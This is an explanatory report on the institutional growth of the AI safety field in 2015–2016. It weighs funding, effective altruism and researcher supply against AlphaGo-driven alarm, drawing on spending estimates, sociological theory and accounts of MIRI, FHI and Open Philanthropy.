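# Supply-Side Explanations for the 2015–2016 Growth of AI Safety Institutions

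## What grew in 2015 and 2016, and the two kinds of explanation

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe such as human extinction. In 2014 two small institutes, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford, did nearly all of this work. By the end of 2016 more than 50 organisations had AI safety programmes, a large philanthropic funder had taken up the subject, and some of the leading AI companies employed people to work on it.

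AI was in the news during those two years, above all when AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat one of the world's strongest Go players. One obvious explanation is that the news alarmed people into acting. The other is that the field would have grown at about the same time without AlphaGo, because donors, trained researchers and a respectable statement of the argument for AI safety were already in place or were arriving for other reasons.

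### The size of the change

Sebastian Farquhar's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimated the field's annual spending from 2014 and forecast its spending for 2017.

| Year | Estimated spending | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75m | – |
| 2015 | $3.28m | +87% |
| 2016 | $6.56m | +100% |
| 2017 (forecast) | $10.5m | +60% |

Spending nearly quadrupled between 2014 and 2016, from only $1.75m, all of it at MIRI and FHI. By 2016 MIRI alone had a budget of that size, and with seven research fellows it was still the largest technical research group in the field. Most of the increase in 2015 came from growth at MIRI and from the first company researchers to take an interest. In 2016 most of it came from many small academic projects and from company hiring, while budgets for AI strategy (the study of policy and long-run consequences) rose by only about 20%.

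Farquhar counts the budgets of organisations that explicitly work to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If an organisation gives only part of its effort to this, the estimate includes a share based on its list of projects. The estimate excludes near-term AI policy and mainstream computer science on verification, auditing or transparency, even where that research might turn out to help. The count therefore depends partly on whether a group labels its work as AI safety. A university group that had studied program verification for years would enter the total once it took a safety grant, though its work might hardly change. Such relabelling probably accounts for some of the growth from two institutes to more than 50 organisations. This is tolerable for a question about institutions, since the adoption of the label is part of what needs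 explaining.

Farquhar's dating of the money matters more, because it can mislead readers who are looking for causes. As far as possible, Farquhar assigns money to the year in which people do the work, not the year in which a donor announces a grant or sets the money aside. That suits a survey of who is working on what. The largest batch of academic grants went out in the second half of 2015, but universities take months to pass money on to the people who will use it. Farquhar therefore counts none of that money in 2015, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and 32% later. A reader who sees spending double in 2016, the year of AlphaGo's most famous victory, may credit AlphaGo with money that a donor had committed the year before. The relevant date for explaining the growth is the decision date, when someone commits the money or the staff.

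The company figures are the least certain part of the estimate. Farquhar talked to some of the researchers involved and to people outside the companies, guessed how much of each researcher's time went to safety, and put the cost of a researcher at $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing. At that rate, the field's entire 2016 spending would have paid for about 22 people. DeepMind probably had three or four full-time equivalents at the end of 2016, most of whom had only just arrived, but this number is based on anecdote and the company had not confirmed it. OpenAI and Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, had perhaps one or so. DeepMind and OpenAI hired several people from MIRI and FHI. When a researcher moves from a thinly funded nonprofit to a company, their cost in Farquhar's model can rise about tenfold while the number of people in the field stays the same.

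So the table is good evidence that the field grew several-fold, but it doesn't reliably show whether growth was faster in 2015 or 2016. The forecast for 2017 is weaker still. Farquhar calls it a very loose guess, had not checked it with the centres whose hiring it depends on, and left out at least one upcoming centre.

### Who the new institutions were

An AI safety institution here means an organisation, research group or funding programme whose stated purpose includes reducing catastrophic risk from advanced AI. The older of the two early institutions, MIRI, was founded in July 2000 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to *Timeline of AI safety*. The other, FHI, dates from 2005, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom led it until it closed in 2024.

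The Future of Life Institute (FLI) joined them in the spring of 2014. It held a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 that brought safety advocates together with leading AI academics, and it then ran the first large grant competition for AI safety research, with $10m from the entrepreneur Elon Musk. The other big source of money was Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that grew out of Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, advised on where that money should go, and in May 2016 it explained publicly why AI risk was a major priority for the year. (It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.)

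When people speak of the growth of these years, they mostly mean five additions. FLI announced its grants on 1 July 2015. OpenAI, a research laboratory whose backers included Musk and the investor Sam Altman, announced its plans on 11 December 2015. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, based in Cambridge, launched at about the same time. The Center for Human-Compatible AI opened at the University of California, Berkeley, in August 2016 under Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. DeepMind's safety group formed at the end of 2016. These additions differ considerably in kind. OpenAI belongs on the list because of its declared purpose, but the great majority of its staff worked on making AI more capable, and Farquhar counts only a small part of it.

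Accounts of the period sometimes confuse three AlphaGo dates. The program beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015. DeepMind withheld the result until 27 January 2016, when *Nature* published the paper describing the system, so before then the win could have influenced only people inside DeepMind or close to it. AlphaGo then beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the history of the game, 4–1 in a match held in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016.

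FLI's grants, OpenAI and the Leverhulme Centre all came before AlphaGo's match in Seoul in March 2016. The Berkeley centre and most of DeepMind's safety hires came after it. This order is suggestive but inconclusive. AlphaGo was not the first striking result of deep learning (the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data), so earlier results may have caused alarm. And a university centre that opens in August may be the result of conversations that began long before March. Farquhar, writing less than a year after the Seoul match, dates the field's rapid growth from the publication of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014 and never mentions AlphaGo, and *Timeline of AI safety* has no entry for either of AlphaGo's matches. These omissions are curious, but they are weak evidence because neither document sets out to explain the growth.

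### Supply-side and demand-side causes

A supply-side cause is growth in the money, people or accepted ideas available for AI safety that does not depend on new evidence about AI's abilities. A demand-side cause is a rise in the perceived need for AI safety work due to news of what AI can do. The most important kind of news is a capability shock, a publicly visible AI result that makes people expect powerful AI sooner.

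The two kinds of explanation differ in whether they depend on new evidence. Suppose a book persuades a donor that superintelligence would be dangerous, using an argument that doesn't rely on any recent AI result. Although the donor is newly worried, the cause is on the supply side because an accepted idea has spread. Suppose another donor has known the argument for years but gives money only after watching AlphaGo win. That cause is on the demand side, even though the money was available all along.

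Some cases are hard to classify. A student might enter machine learning because deep learning has begun to work, and later turn to safety for philosophical reasons. Progress in AI brought that student to where the safety groups could reach them, but it did so without alarming anyone. A fortune made in AI company shares is hard to classify for the same reason. In these cases it is better to drop the labels and ask what would have happened if the AI results of those years had not come and everything else had stayed the same.

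"Supply" here means the resources available to the founder of an institution, not the supply curve of economics. In the labour market for researchers, donors are buyers, so new philanthropic money shifts the demand curve outward and tends to raise researchers' pay. Newly trained researchers shift the supply curve outward and tend to lower it. Both count as supply-side causes in this report because both add to what a founder can draw on. If money arrives faster than trained people do, salaries will rise before the amount of research does, and a spending series like Farquhar's will overstate how much new work the money bought.

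### Resources and grievances

The contrast is much older than AI safety. In the 1960s and early 1970s, the most influential American theories of social movements started from grievances, in which people grow discontented, come to share a belief about the cause, and then organise. McCarthy and Zald (1977), in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, doubted that discontent and movements were so closely linked. Several studies had found little or no relation between people's actual or felt deprivation and whether they took part in collective action. McCarthy and Zald were willing to assume that any society has enough discontent to support a movement, provided the movement is well organised and has the backing of an established elite. They therefore sought to explain how organisers obtain money, labour, facilities and legitimacy.

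One of their cases is the campaign for Medicare, the American public health insurance for the elderly. Older people no doubt needed help with medical bills, but they formed lobbying groups only after the legislation was before Congress and the American Medical Association had claimed that older people were not complaining. A group created by the trade-union federation AFL-CIO did the organising.

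Three hypotheses extend the argument to growth. As people and institutions have more discretionary time and money, social movements as a whole receive more of both. This makes new organisations, and whole new families of organisations, more likely to form and compete for those resources. Whatever resources the intended beneficiaries have, organisations also become more likely as resources grow among "conscience" supporters, people who back a cause without standing to gain directly from it. *The Trend of Social Movements in America* (1973), an earlier essay by the same two sociologists, had described a problem for the grievance theories. Rising incomes should satisfy wants and so reduce protest, yet movement organisations multiplied as America grew richer. The essay explained this by arguing that foundations, churches and paid staff had increasingly taken over functions that a mass membership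 used to serve.

AI safety around 2015 fits this picture fairly well. Its largest group of intended beneficiaries is future generations, who cannot donate or protest, and a few wealthy donors and a small professional staff did nearly everything. The fit is imperfect because donors who fear extinction within their lifetimes are also trying to protect themselves.

However, McCarthy and Zald acknowledge that their hypotheses about the total growth of movements don't predict which cause will benefit. The additional philanthropic money in 2015 could have gone to pandemic preparedness or factory-farmed animals, and some of it did. A supply-side explanation of AI safety's growth must therefore include a reason other than news about AI for why money went to that field.

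They also argue that organisers can define and even create the discontent they then appeal to, which complicates demand-side explanations. Some of the alarm about AI in 2015 came from conferences, open letters and books that safety advocates had organised, paid for or written. A rise in public worry that follows such a campaign is a product of resources already in the field. Worry counts as a demand-side cause only if it traces back to something an AI system did.

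### Why nonprofits form

Economists' explanations of why nonprofit organisations exist divide in a similar way. Salamon and Anheier (1998) set out the main ones in *Social Origins of Civil Society*. One, from the economist Burton Weisbrod, is a demand theory. Markets undersupply public goods, which everyone enjoys whether or not they pay, and a democratic government supplies only what the median voter wants. People who want more, or want something different, turn to nonprofits. AI safety is close to a pure case, because research that prevents a catastrophe protects everyone, and in 2014 the median voter had no view on AI safety.

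Estelle James argued that unmet demand is necessary but not sufficient, because somebody also needs a reason to found the organisation. Her best-known examples of such founders are religious bodies, which open schools and hospitals to win adherents, so nonprofits should be most common where several faiths compete. To apply her argument to AI safety, we would look for a group whose motives for founding organisations don't depend on the latest AI results. The nearest counterpart is effective altruism, a movement that ranks causes and tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good.

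This literature also shows that supply and demand explanations are hard to tell apart in practice. James (1993), in *Why is there proportionately more enrollment in private schools in some countries?*, attributes both the demand for different kinds of schooling and the supply of nonprofit founders to a country's cultural, and especially religious, diversity. If diversity drives both, a correlation between diversity and the number of schools doesn't show whether demand or supply was responsible. Badelt (1997), in *Entrepreneurship theories of the non-profit sector*, considers the argument that growth in the number of nonprofits is a sign of energetic founders, and objects that this holds only if every founding is defined as entrepreneurship. Most of the evidence that fits supply theories also fits demand theories, and Badelt concludes that the two complement each other more than they compete.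 Salamon and Anheier tested five existing theories, including James's and Weisbrod's, against data on the size, composition and financing of the nonprofit sector in a handful of countries, and found none of them adequate.

Counting new AI safety organisations therefore can't show which kind of explanation is right. Statistics can help when there are many comparable cases. *Organizational genesis in the nonprofit sector*, for example, uses logistic regression on data from 123 American metropolitan areas to weigh demand-side against supply-side explanations for new workplace-charity fundraisers. AI safety in 2015 and 2016 is a single case, so the evidence has to come from the order of events, the people involved, and comparisons with other causes and other years.

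### Events that focus attention

The best-developed demand-side theory comes from political science. In 1984 John Kingdon proposed that three streams run through policymaking more or less independently: problems, policy proposals and politics. As DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe the framework, a "policy window" occasionally opens, a brief opportunity to join the three and get an issue onto the agenda. A crisis or disaster can open one. Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster*, turned this into a theory of focusing events, based on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Mowl (2005), in *Disaster Politics and Agenda Setting*, lists the parts of the definition: the event is sudden and rare, it can reasonably be called harmful or seen as a sign of future harm, the harm falls on a particular place or community, and the public and policymakers learn of it at the same time.

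AlphaGo meets some of these conditions. It was sudden, at least to outsiders, many of whom had expected computers to need years more to master Go. From January 2016, everyone outside a small circle learned of each result at the same time. But it hurt no one. Anyone can see the harm in an oil spill, but a lost game of Go is a sign of danger only to people who already accept an argument that capable machines could lead to catastrophe. To everyone else it was a triumph of engineering, and much of the press covered it that way. So even the demand-side explanation depends on ideas that were already circulating.

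Kingdon's framework has the same feature, since a window helps only those who have a proposal ready when it opens. Even a striking event may have no effect. Birkland and Schwaeble (2019), in *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, stress that focusing events work differently at different times and in different policy fields, and Birkland (2018) argues that Kingdon's original notion of them was too broad. Most of this research also concerns governments. A private donor needs neither a majority nor a window and can act just as easily in a year with little news, which is some reason to expect news to matter less to foundations than to legislatures.

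### What each explanation predicts

The two kinds of explanation differ most clearly in the timing they predict. If demand drove the growth, decisions should cluster in the months after capability shocks, which for AlphaGo means after January or March 2016. If supply drove it, decisions should instead follow the dates when a fortune became available for giving, a funder finished its search for causes, a book was published, or a cohort of researchers finished its training.

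The two explanations also differ in who should have joined the field. If alarm at the news drove the growth, it should have brought in donors and scientists with no earlier tie to MIRI, FHI or effective altruism. If supply drove it, founders, first hires and grant recipients should have come largely from existing networks. This test doesn't separate the explanations cleanly, because someone who is alarmed by a Go match and wants to help will probably contact the people already working on the problem.

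A funder with several causes allows a cleaner comparison. Open Philanthropy was expanding in many directions in these years. If its AI safety grants grew no faster than its grants to a cause unaffected by AI news, the growth of its budget would be enough to explain the increase. Only faster growth would need an explanation specific to AI, and that explanation might be an argument rather than an event.

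Other periods can also help test the two explanations. On a demand-side account, AI results that caught the public's attention when the field had little money should still have produced some institutions. On a supply-side account, those results should have produced little more than headlines, and a sudden loss of money should shrink the field even while AI is advancing quickly.

The reasons people gave at the time are also evidence, though they can't all be taken at face value. If a funder wrote in 2016 that recent progress had changed its view of when powerful AI might arrive, it was reporting a demand-side cause. But a funder that mentioned AlphaGo in passing may only have wanted an example readers would recognise.

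The two kinds of explanation could also combine in different ways. A capability shock might only have led donors to make planned grants earlier, in which case growth should have slowed afterwards because those grants had already been made. Or it might have raised the total amount donors were willing to give, in which case spending should have stayed on a higher path after the news faded.

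## The effective altruism movement as a source of donors, staff and priorities

Effective altruism is the leading candidate among supply-side explanations for why donors and recruits chose AI over other causes, because its members compared causes as a matter of principle and some of them came to work for a large funder.

A small group of philosophers and charity workers at Oxford coined the name "effective altruism" in 2011, according to *Information Visualization for Effective Altruism* (2022). In 2016 the philosopher William MacAskill, who led the group, helped define it as using evidence and reason to find out how to benefit others as much as possible, and acting on the answer. The definition doesn't specify a cause, so supporters may fund malaria nets or AI research, depending on which they conclude would do more good.

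### How a movement about giving could build institutions

Effective altruists usually compare causes by how much is at stake (importance), how much extra work would help (tractability) and how few resources the cause already has (neglectedness). In 2014 AI safety was very neglected, receiving $1.75m a year. It also scored high on importance with anyone who accepted that advanced AI could cause human extinction. It was weakest on tractability, since nobody could show that research would reduce the danger. Applying these criteria could be enough to persuade a donor with no interest in computers to support AI safety.

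News can move a cause up or down such a ranking. A striking AI result may make the danger seem closer, which raises the cause's importance. If it also alarms other donors, the cause becomes less neglected and drops in the ranking. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and later led Open Philanthropy, described a worry of this kind in Open Philanthropy's 2016 retrospective *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. In early 2015, just as he was coming to see the case for the cause, he thought Musk's gift and the recent public attention might already have filled the gap.

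People have to act on a ranking of causes before it can lead to new institutions. Giving What We Can, one of the movement's early organisations, asks its members to pledge a tenth of their income. Another, 80,000 Hours, gives career advice. Some of the people it advises "earn to give", taking a highly paid job to donate more. Others work on a cause directly, which in AI safety means joining the staff of new institutions.

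Pledges from ordinary members could not have paid for much of the growth. If each member earned $60,000 and gave a tenth of it to AI safety, it would have taken nearly 1,100 members to cover the field's 2016 spending of $6.56m, and 50 to fund a single company researcher at Farquhar's rate of $300,000. The movement also concentrated on malaria nets, deworming and kidney donation in its early years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*.

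The movement's most productive step was probably to place people inside a grant-maker backed by a billionaire's fortune, which can outspend the movement's whole membership. Nick Beckstead moved from FHI to Open Philanthropy, and a number of his colleagues there and at GiveWell identified as effective altruists. Such staff can make a grant more likely without lobbying for the cause, because they already know the organisations and the arguments. This saves time, which can be scarcer than money at a young foundation. Karnofsky says a major reason Open Philanthropy had not earlier made grants to help the movement grow was the staff time they would probably take.

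Since January 2024, the renamed Open Philanthropy has put more than $205m into groups working on the arrival of very powerful AI, according to Transformer, an AI publication that it mainly funds. Transformer also reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has hired former staff of both Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours. It says effective altruists dominate AI safety in a way they never dominated global health, partly because they took up the subject early.

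### The movement's growth before 2015

Most of the dates for the movement's early growth come from Karnofsky's retrospective. They are easier to interpret alongside the dates for concern about AI.

| Year | Concern about AI | Organised effective giving |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Founding of MIRI | |
| 2003 | Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips | |
| 2005 | Founding of FHI | |
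| 2007 | Future effective altruists press the case on Karnofsky | Founding of GiveWell |
| 2010 | | Essay and prize contest on charity at Less Wrong |
| 2011 | | Coining of "effective altruism" |
| 2012 | | Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours become full-time organisations |
| 2013 | | The term comes into prominent use |
| 2014 | Publication of *Superintelligence* | |
| 2015 | Puerto Rico conference | First EA Global conferences |

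Yudkowsky started Less Wrong, a web forum about rationality. Karnofsky believes that members rarely discussed charity there before 2010, when one member posted a case for giving generously and effectively and the forum then held a contest for the best article on efficient charity.

The right-hand column fits a supply-side explanation fairly well. The movement had full-time staff three years before FLI announced its grants, and people who changed career in 2012 or 2013 would have been ready for new posts at about the time they appeared. But deep learning also first won wide attention among computer scientists in 2012, so progress in AI may have helped the movement's later growth, though the Less Wrong essay and contest came too early to have benefited from it.

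However, milestones are a weak measure of supply, because AI safety depended on how many donors and job candidates put AI first, and that number could have stayed small while the movement as a whole grew quickly. The movement's effect on a single large funder is easier to trace.

### Karnofsky's change of mind about the community

Open Philanthropy deliberately gave a few individuals great weight in its decisions, so Karnofsky's opinion of the movement directly affected its grants. He first met the people he calls "pre-effective-altruists" in 2007, before anyone used the term "effective altruist", and the group seemed to him to be mainly interested in things other than altruism. Two of them, Michael Vassar and Carl Shulman, pointed him to Bostrom's argument that reducing existential risk was the most promising way to do good, and told him that AI was a particularly important part of it.

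He enjoyed their company and their habit of spelling out the reasons for every belief, but he strongly doubted that he should change his priorities because of them. Nobody in the group had achievements or endorsements that impressed him, and he had found some of them hard to work with and poor at running organisations. Their projects were vastly ambitious and offered few chances to learn from results. Their arguments were short and abstract, and when he tried them on friends, the friends usually said they seemed crazy but were hard to refute. He even counted his own enjoyment as a reason for doubt, because he suspected that both he and the group overrated arguments in their favourite style.

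From 2007 until at least 2012, the head of a charity evaluator knew the people and the argument and liked both, but was unwilling to act on the argument. This is evidence that contact with the movement's forerunners did not produce money on its own.

Holden Karnofsky's opinion of the movement changed most because his view of AI risk had changed, mainly with the reception of Bostrom's book and the Puerto Rico conference. He came to see what he had taken for the group's strange obsession as early insight. He had also got to know its members better after moving to San Francisco in 2013 and visiting Britain in 2014 and 2015. He had associated MIRI's supporters with the claim that even an infinitesimal chance of preventing extinction justifies a donation, but key staff at MIRI and FHI instead defended probabilities of at least 1% or 10% for the scenarios that worried them. Several of the movement's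 organisations had lasted longer and seemed better run than he had predicted. The movement had also brought GiveWell and Open Philanthropy attention, donors and strong job candidates, though he calls the effect of these accomplishments on his opinion moderate.

Karnofsky also came to trust the movement's judgment about causes. Between 2013 and 2015, Open Philanthropy chose its focus areas by importance, neglectedness and tractability. Most of the causes that excited effective altruists met these criteria, including farm animal welfare, biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and AI risk. Progress in AI can't explain the choice of farm animal welfare or pandemic preparedness. A funder that was adopting the movement's causes in general would probably have seriously considered AI even without AlphaGo.

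The agreement between 80,000 Hours and Open Philanthropy is weaker evidence that the causes were well chosen than agreement between unconnected organizations would be. Both rank causes by the same three criteria, and Open Philanthropy employed people from the movement, so the two were bound to agree more often. Open Philanthropy also took up immigration policy and land-use reform, however, so it wasn't simply copying a list.

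Karnofsky thought his changing social circle was a factor in shaping his opinions, but "a relatively minor one". His housemate Beckstead had passed on other people's views, but his other housemates were only loosely attached to the movement and he saw little of its members socially. People tend to underrate how much their friends influence them, so this estimate may be too low. It also covers only his social life, and the professional influence he reports in the same document is large. By 2016 he regarded the movement as the nearest thing Open Philanthropy had to a peer group, and as the most likely place to find people who had already thought hard about an unusual cause.

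### Forums, careers, forecasts and prizes

In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (*First Monday*, 2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton studied how the movement keeps recruiting people and keeps them working on the same questions. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. According to Ahmed's summary for CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, they examined web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

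The community's forums, career advice, forecasts and prizes reinforce one another. On the forums, members publish research without peer review and build on each other's work within days. Career advice turns interested students into job candidates. Forecasts give members specific claims about the future to debate, and prizes pay newcomers to work on the field's questions. *Field-building* also describes how members have spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations, which keeps their ideas circulating outside the group. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls the study an ethnography and draws on it to warn that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and that its members may come to think too much alike.

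Ahmed explained the method in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an interview on the philosophy podcast Overthink. The group began in 2022 by looking at grants from the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic fund of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, and then at who did AI safety work, what they had studied and what they read. They also examined 80,000 Hours, including its job boards, sorted by cause. Ahmed found most interviewees earnest, and not all of them called themselves effective altruists.

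The study's sample begins with grants from Bankman-Fried, a prominent effective altruist, so it will be full of people with ties to the movement. A university group that worked on safe software and had never heard of 80,000 Hours would be much less likely to appear in it. The study is therefore better evidence of how the community sustained itself than of how much of the field belonged to it.

It also describes 2022, seven years after the growth began. Some of what it describes already existed by 2015. Less Wrong was a busy forum in 2010, its charity contest was a small prize competition, and 80,000 Hours had full-time staff from 2012. Forecasting platforms and large AI safety prizes mostly came later, so they can have contributed little to the institutions of 2015.

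### The charge that ideology and money made the field

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for research on bias in AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres give a much more hostile account. Torres formerly supported longtermism, the view that effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics. Gebru (2022) wrote in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* that the effective altruism movement's ideology was now driving the research agenda of AI as a whole.

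Gebru and Torres later coined the acronym TESCREAL for a bundle of seven outlooks: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises their 2024 paper of the same name. Gebru and Torres read the writings of leading figures, used investigative reporting to trace funding between organisations, and drew on histories of eugenics. They argue that all seven outlooks are closely connected to transhumanism, the project of improving human beings through technology, which twentieth-century eugenicists first developed. Billionaires sympathetic to the bundle, including Musk and Moskovitz, have given it tens of billions of dollars. Gebru and Torres argue that this money and these beliefs drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any intellectual task,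 and that the language of safety helps the companies in the race escape responsibility for the harm their products already do.

Burrell and Metcalf (2024) take up the argument in *Introduction for the special issue*, which opened the *First Monday* issue containing both papers. They argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists appear to limit what mainstream computer scientists can publish. *Whose Safety?* (2026) draws on both papers to argue that the movement's ideas about catastrophe have shaped AI companies' published safety policies, few of which cover discrimination.

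Gebru and Torres's charge is partly right about 2015 and 2016. A few rich men did pay for much of the growth, and the beliefs behind AI safety were older than the AI results of those years. But "tens of billions" cannot refer to AI safety in this period, since even $10bn would be about 1,500 times what the field spent in 2016. Gebru and Torres are mainly trying to explain the race to build AGI, and most of that money must have gone to other things or come later.

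The bundle also includes people who want opposite things, as Ozy Brennan points out in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delay will cause deaths. Shared assumptions may explain why both men consider AI so important, but not why one of them founded a safety institute and the other opposes such efforts. Brennan adds that plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism, and that every social movement raises funds, recruits and courts officials. Brennan sees the real disagreement as factual, because people who think AI might kill everyone within 30 years will give it priority, while those who don't will worry more about climate change.

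If donors would have funded AI safety whether or not the danger was real, the field's size is not evidence for or against the danger. But close ties between funders and researchers do make agreement among members weaker evidence. Transformer reports that people in the field often share offices, friends and partners, and warns that groupthink can be mistaken for truth in such a setting.

### Which came first

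Concern about AI is older than effective altruism, so the movement cannot have been its original source. MIRI had existed for eleven years when the Oxford group chose the name "effective altruism". *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) also traces AI safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and treats effective altruism as a heavy influence on the field's later course.

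Some of the people who helped build the effective altruism movement were already worried about AI. The people Karnofsky met in 2007 talked about AI and rationality first and organised around charity later. Others came to effective altruism through GiveWell and the campaign against global poverty. Karnofsky's recollections give the AI side too much prominence because he deliberately leaves out people he first met as GiveWell donors, as well as figures such as Peter Singer, the philosopher who argued that the rich must help the poor.

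Mollie Gleiberman, a researcher whose work Ahmed recommends in the Overthink interview, goes further by distinguishing a "public" effective altruism, focused on causes such as animal welfare, from a "core" focused on AI and transhumanist ideas. Ahmed describes the core as gaining acceptance through the respectability of the rest. The dates are compatible with this account, but Open Philanthropy's record fits it badly. Karnofsky came to the movement through ordinary charity evaluation and resisted the AI argument for years, and Open Philanthropy chose farm animals and pandemics as causes in their own right. Two groups that met and gradually influenced each other would have left much the same evidence without anyone planning it.

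The movement therefore enlarged a concern that already existed but had attracted little money. By 2014 effective altruists could offer trained recruits and a sympathetic hearing at a foundation backed by billions of dollars. Musk was another source of supply, since he paid for FLI's grants. Karnofsky credits people in the movement with much, but not all, of the attention that AI risk had received by 2015.

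From 2016 the influence clearly ran in both directions. Karnofsky had gained new respect for the movement, largely because it had recognized the importance of AI early. Open Philanthropy now wanted to make grants to help the movement grow, and Beckstead was in charge of this work. A larger movement would in turn send more donors and recruits to AI safety. Such feedback can greatly amplify a modest initial effect, but this funding began too late to have caused the decisions of 2015.

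## Researchers trained at MIRI and FHI

Donors who decided in 2015 to support AI safety needed someone to fund, and new institutions needed staff who already knew the subject. MIRI and FHI were the obvious places to find these people, but in 2014 they had only about twelve researchers between them, some of whom worked on other subjects.

### How MIRI found its researchers

MIRI studied the mathematics of how an AI system should reason, for instance about copies of itself or about claims it has no time to prove. Few people had worked on these problems, so MIRI had to find mathematicians and computer scientists and teach them the subject. MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) describes how the institute began preparing to grow after the Puerto Rico conference. MIRI set up six summer workshops on open problems and a summer fellows programme, which it ran with the Center for Applied Rationality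 (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills.

Scott Garrabrant, for example, joined MIRI through its workshops. At the first workshop of 2015, he proposed a conjecture about what would follow if a mathematical statement were false. Another researcher later disproved the conjecture. MIRI made Garrabrant a paid research associate and then, in December, a full-time research fellow. According to Malo Bourgon's *2015 in review* (2016), the workshops and the three-week fellows programme led directly to only one other job offer.

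MIRI also tried people out as research associates. Associates had mostly been unpaid collaborators, but after a successful fundraiser in the summer of 2015, MIRI began paying them to spend significant time on its research problems while they stayed at other institutions. They included Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Abram Demski, whom MIRI hired as a research fellow the following year (MIRI, 2016).

MIRI's research team doubled in 2015, from three people to six. In the first half of 2016 it put less effort into growth so it could settle in the new staff. It had hoped to reach about ten researchers but ended the year with seven. Experienced people had to teach the newcomers, so a team this small could not grow much faster even when it had the money.

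The 2015 programmes came too late to staff the institutions founded that year, and most of their direct recruits went to MIRI. The programmes were also partly a result of the field's growth. Bourgon writes that MIRI planned to expand after seeing interest rise in 2014, and that the response to Bostrom's book and the Puerto Rico conference encouraged it to expand faster.

### Research posts at FHI

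People at FHI learned the subject mainly by holding research posts. Anders Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that in its first years the institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. They sometimes took on less relevant work to pay the bills, and their first major project was an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement. AI became a main subject at FHI around 2011. The institute held its first AI conference in January 2011, where Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind spoke. It hired Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 as technical AI safety researchers.

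With more money, FHI could have hired more people. In Nick Beckstead's *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, who managed the institute, recalled advertising a post about eighteen months earlier. FHI would have liked to fund four highly qualified applicants but could afford only one. It hired another a year later, and a third soon went to a different project. Beckstead, by then a research fellow at FHI, thought he had himself been someone the institute wanted but couldn't afford.

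Ó hÉigeartaigh expected talent to become a more serious constraint only if a large sum, such as £2m, arrived at short notice, and he thought a more systematic search would solve the problem. He had reason to stress the shortage of money, since the conversation was about how much more funding FHI could use. Beckstead also warned readers of his own bias as an employee. But the account of the four applicants is specific, and FHI later hired one of those it had turned away.

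The available figures for the two institutes are not quite comparable from year to year.

| Year | MIRI researchers | MIRI money | FHI people | FHI money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | – | – | 7 full-time researchers | – |
| 2013 | – | slightly more than in 2014 | – | £700,000 budget |
| 2014 | 3 | $1.24m raised | 12 staff, including 9 researchers | – |
| 2015 | 6 | $1.58m raised | about 18, including associates | – |
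| 2016 | 7 | $1.75m budget | about 24, including associates | about £1m a year |

The 2012 count comes from *Room for more funding at the Future of Humanity Institute*, and FHI's 2016 budget comes from a grant page that Open Philanthropy (2017) published the following March. FHI's *Annual Review 2016* reports growth of one third that year, which implies the figure of about 18 for 2015. FHI also had four active research associates in 2014, so on the broader definition it grew from about 16 people to 24 in two years. Neither institute could have filled dozens of posts elsewhere without giving up its own staff.

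### Where their people went

Several of those who left went into grant-making. Dewey's fellowship at FHI had funding until the summer of 2015. That year he helped FLI run its grant competition, and by the time of Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), he was its programme officer for AI risk. Beckstead also moved from FHI to Open Philanthropy and investigated a $100,000 grant to FLI. Luke Muehlhauser led MIRI until 2015, when Nate Soares took over. By that August, Muehlhauser was a research analyst at GiveWell, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015).

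Ó hÉigeartaigh helped build the new Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. In April 2014 he was increasing the share of his time he spent there from 30% to 80%, while the centre was still looking for the money to start a research programme. Katja Grace, whose research MIRI had supported, ran AI Impacts, an independent project on the future of AI. *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) announced $8,700 from FHI and $49,310 from FLI, enough to employ one part-time researcher until September 2016.

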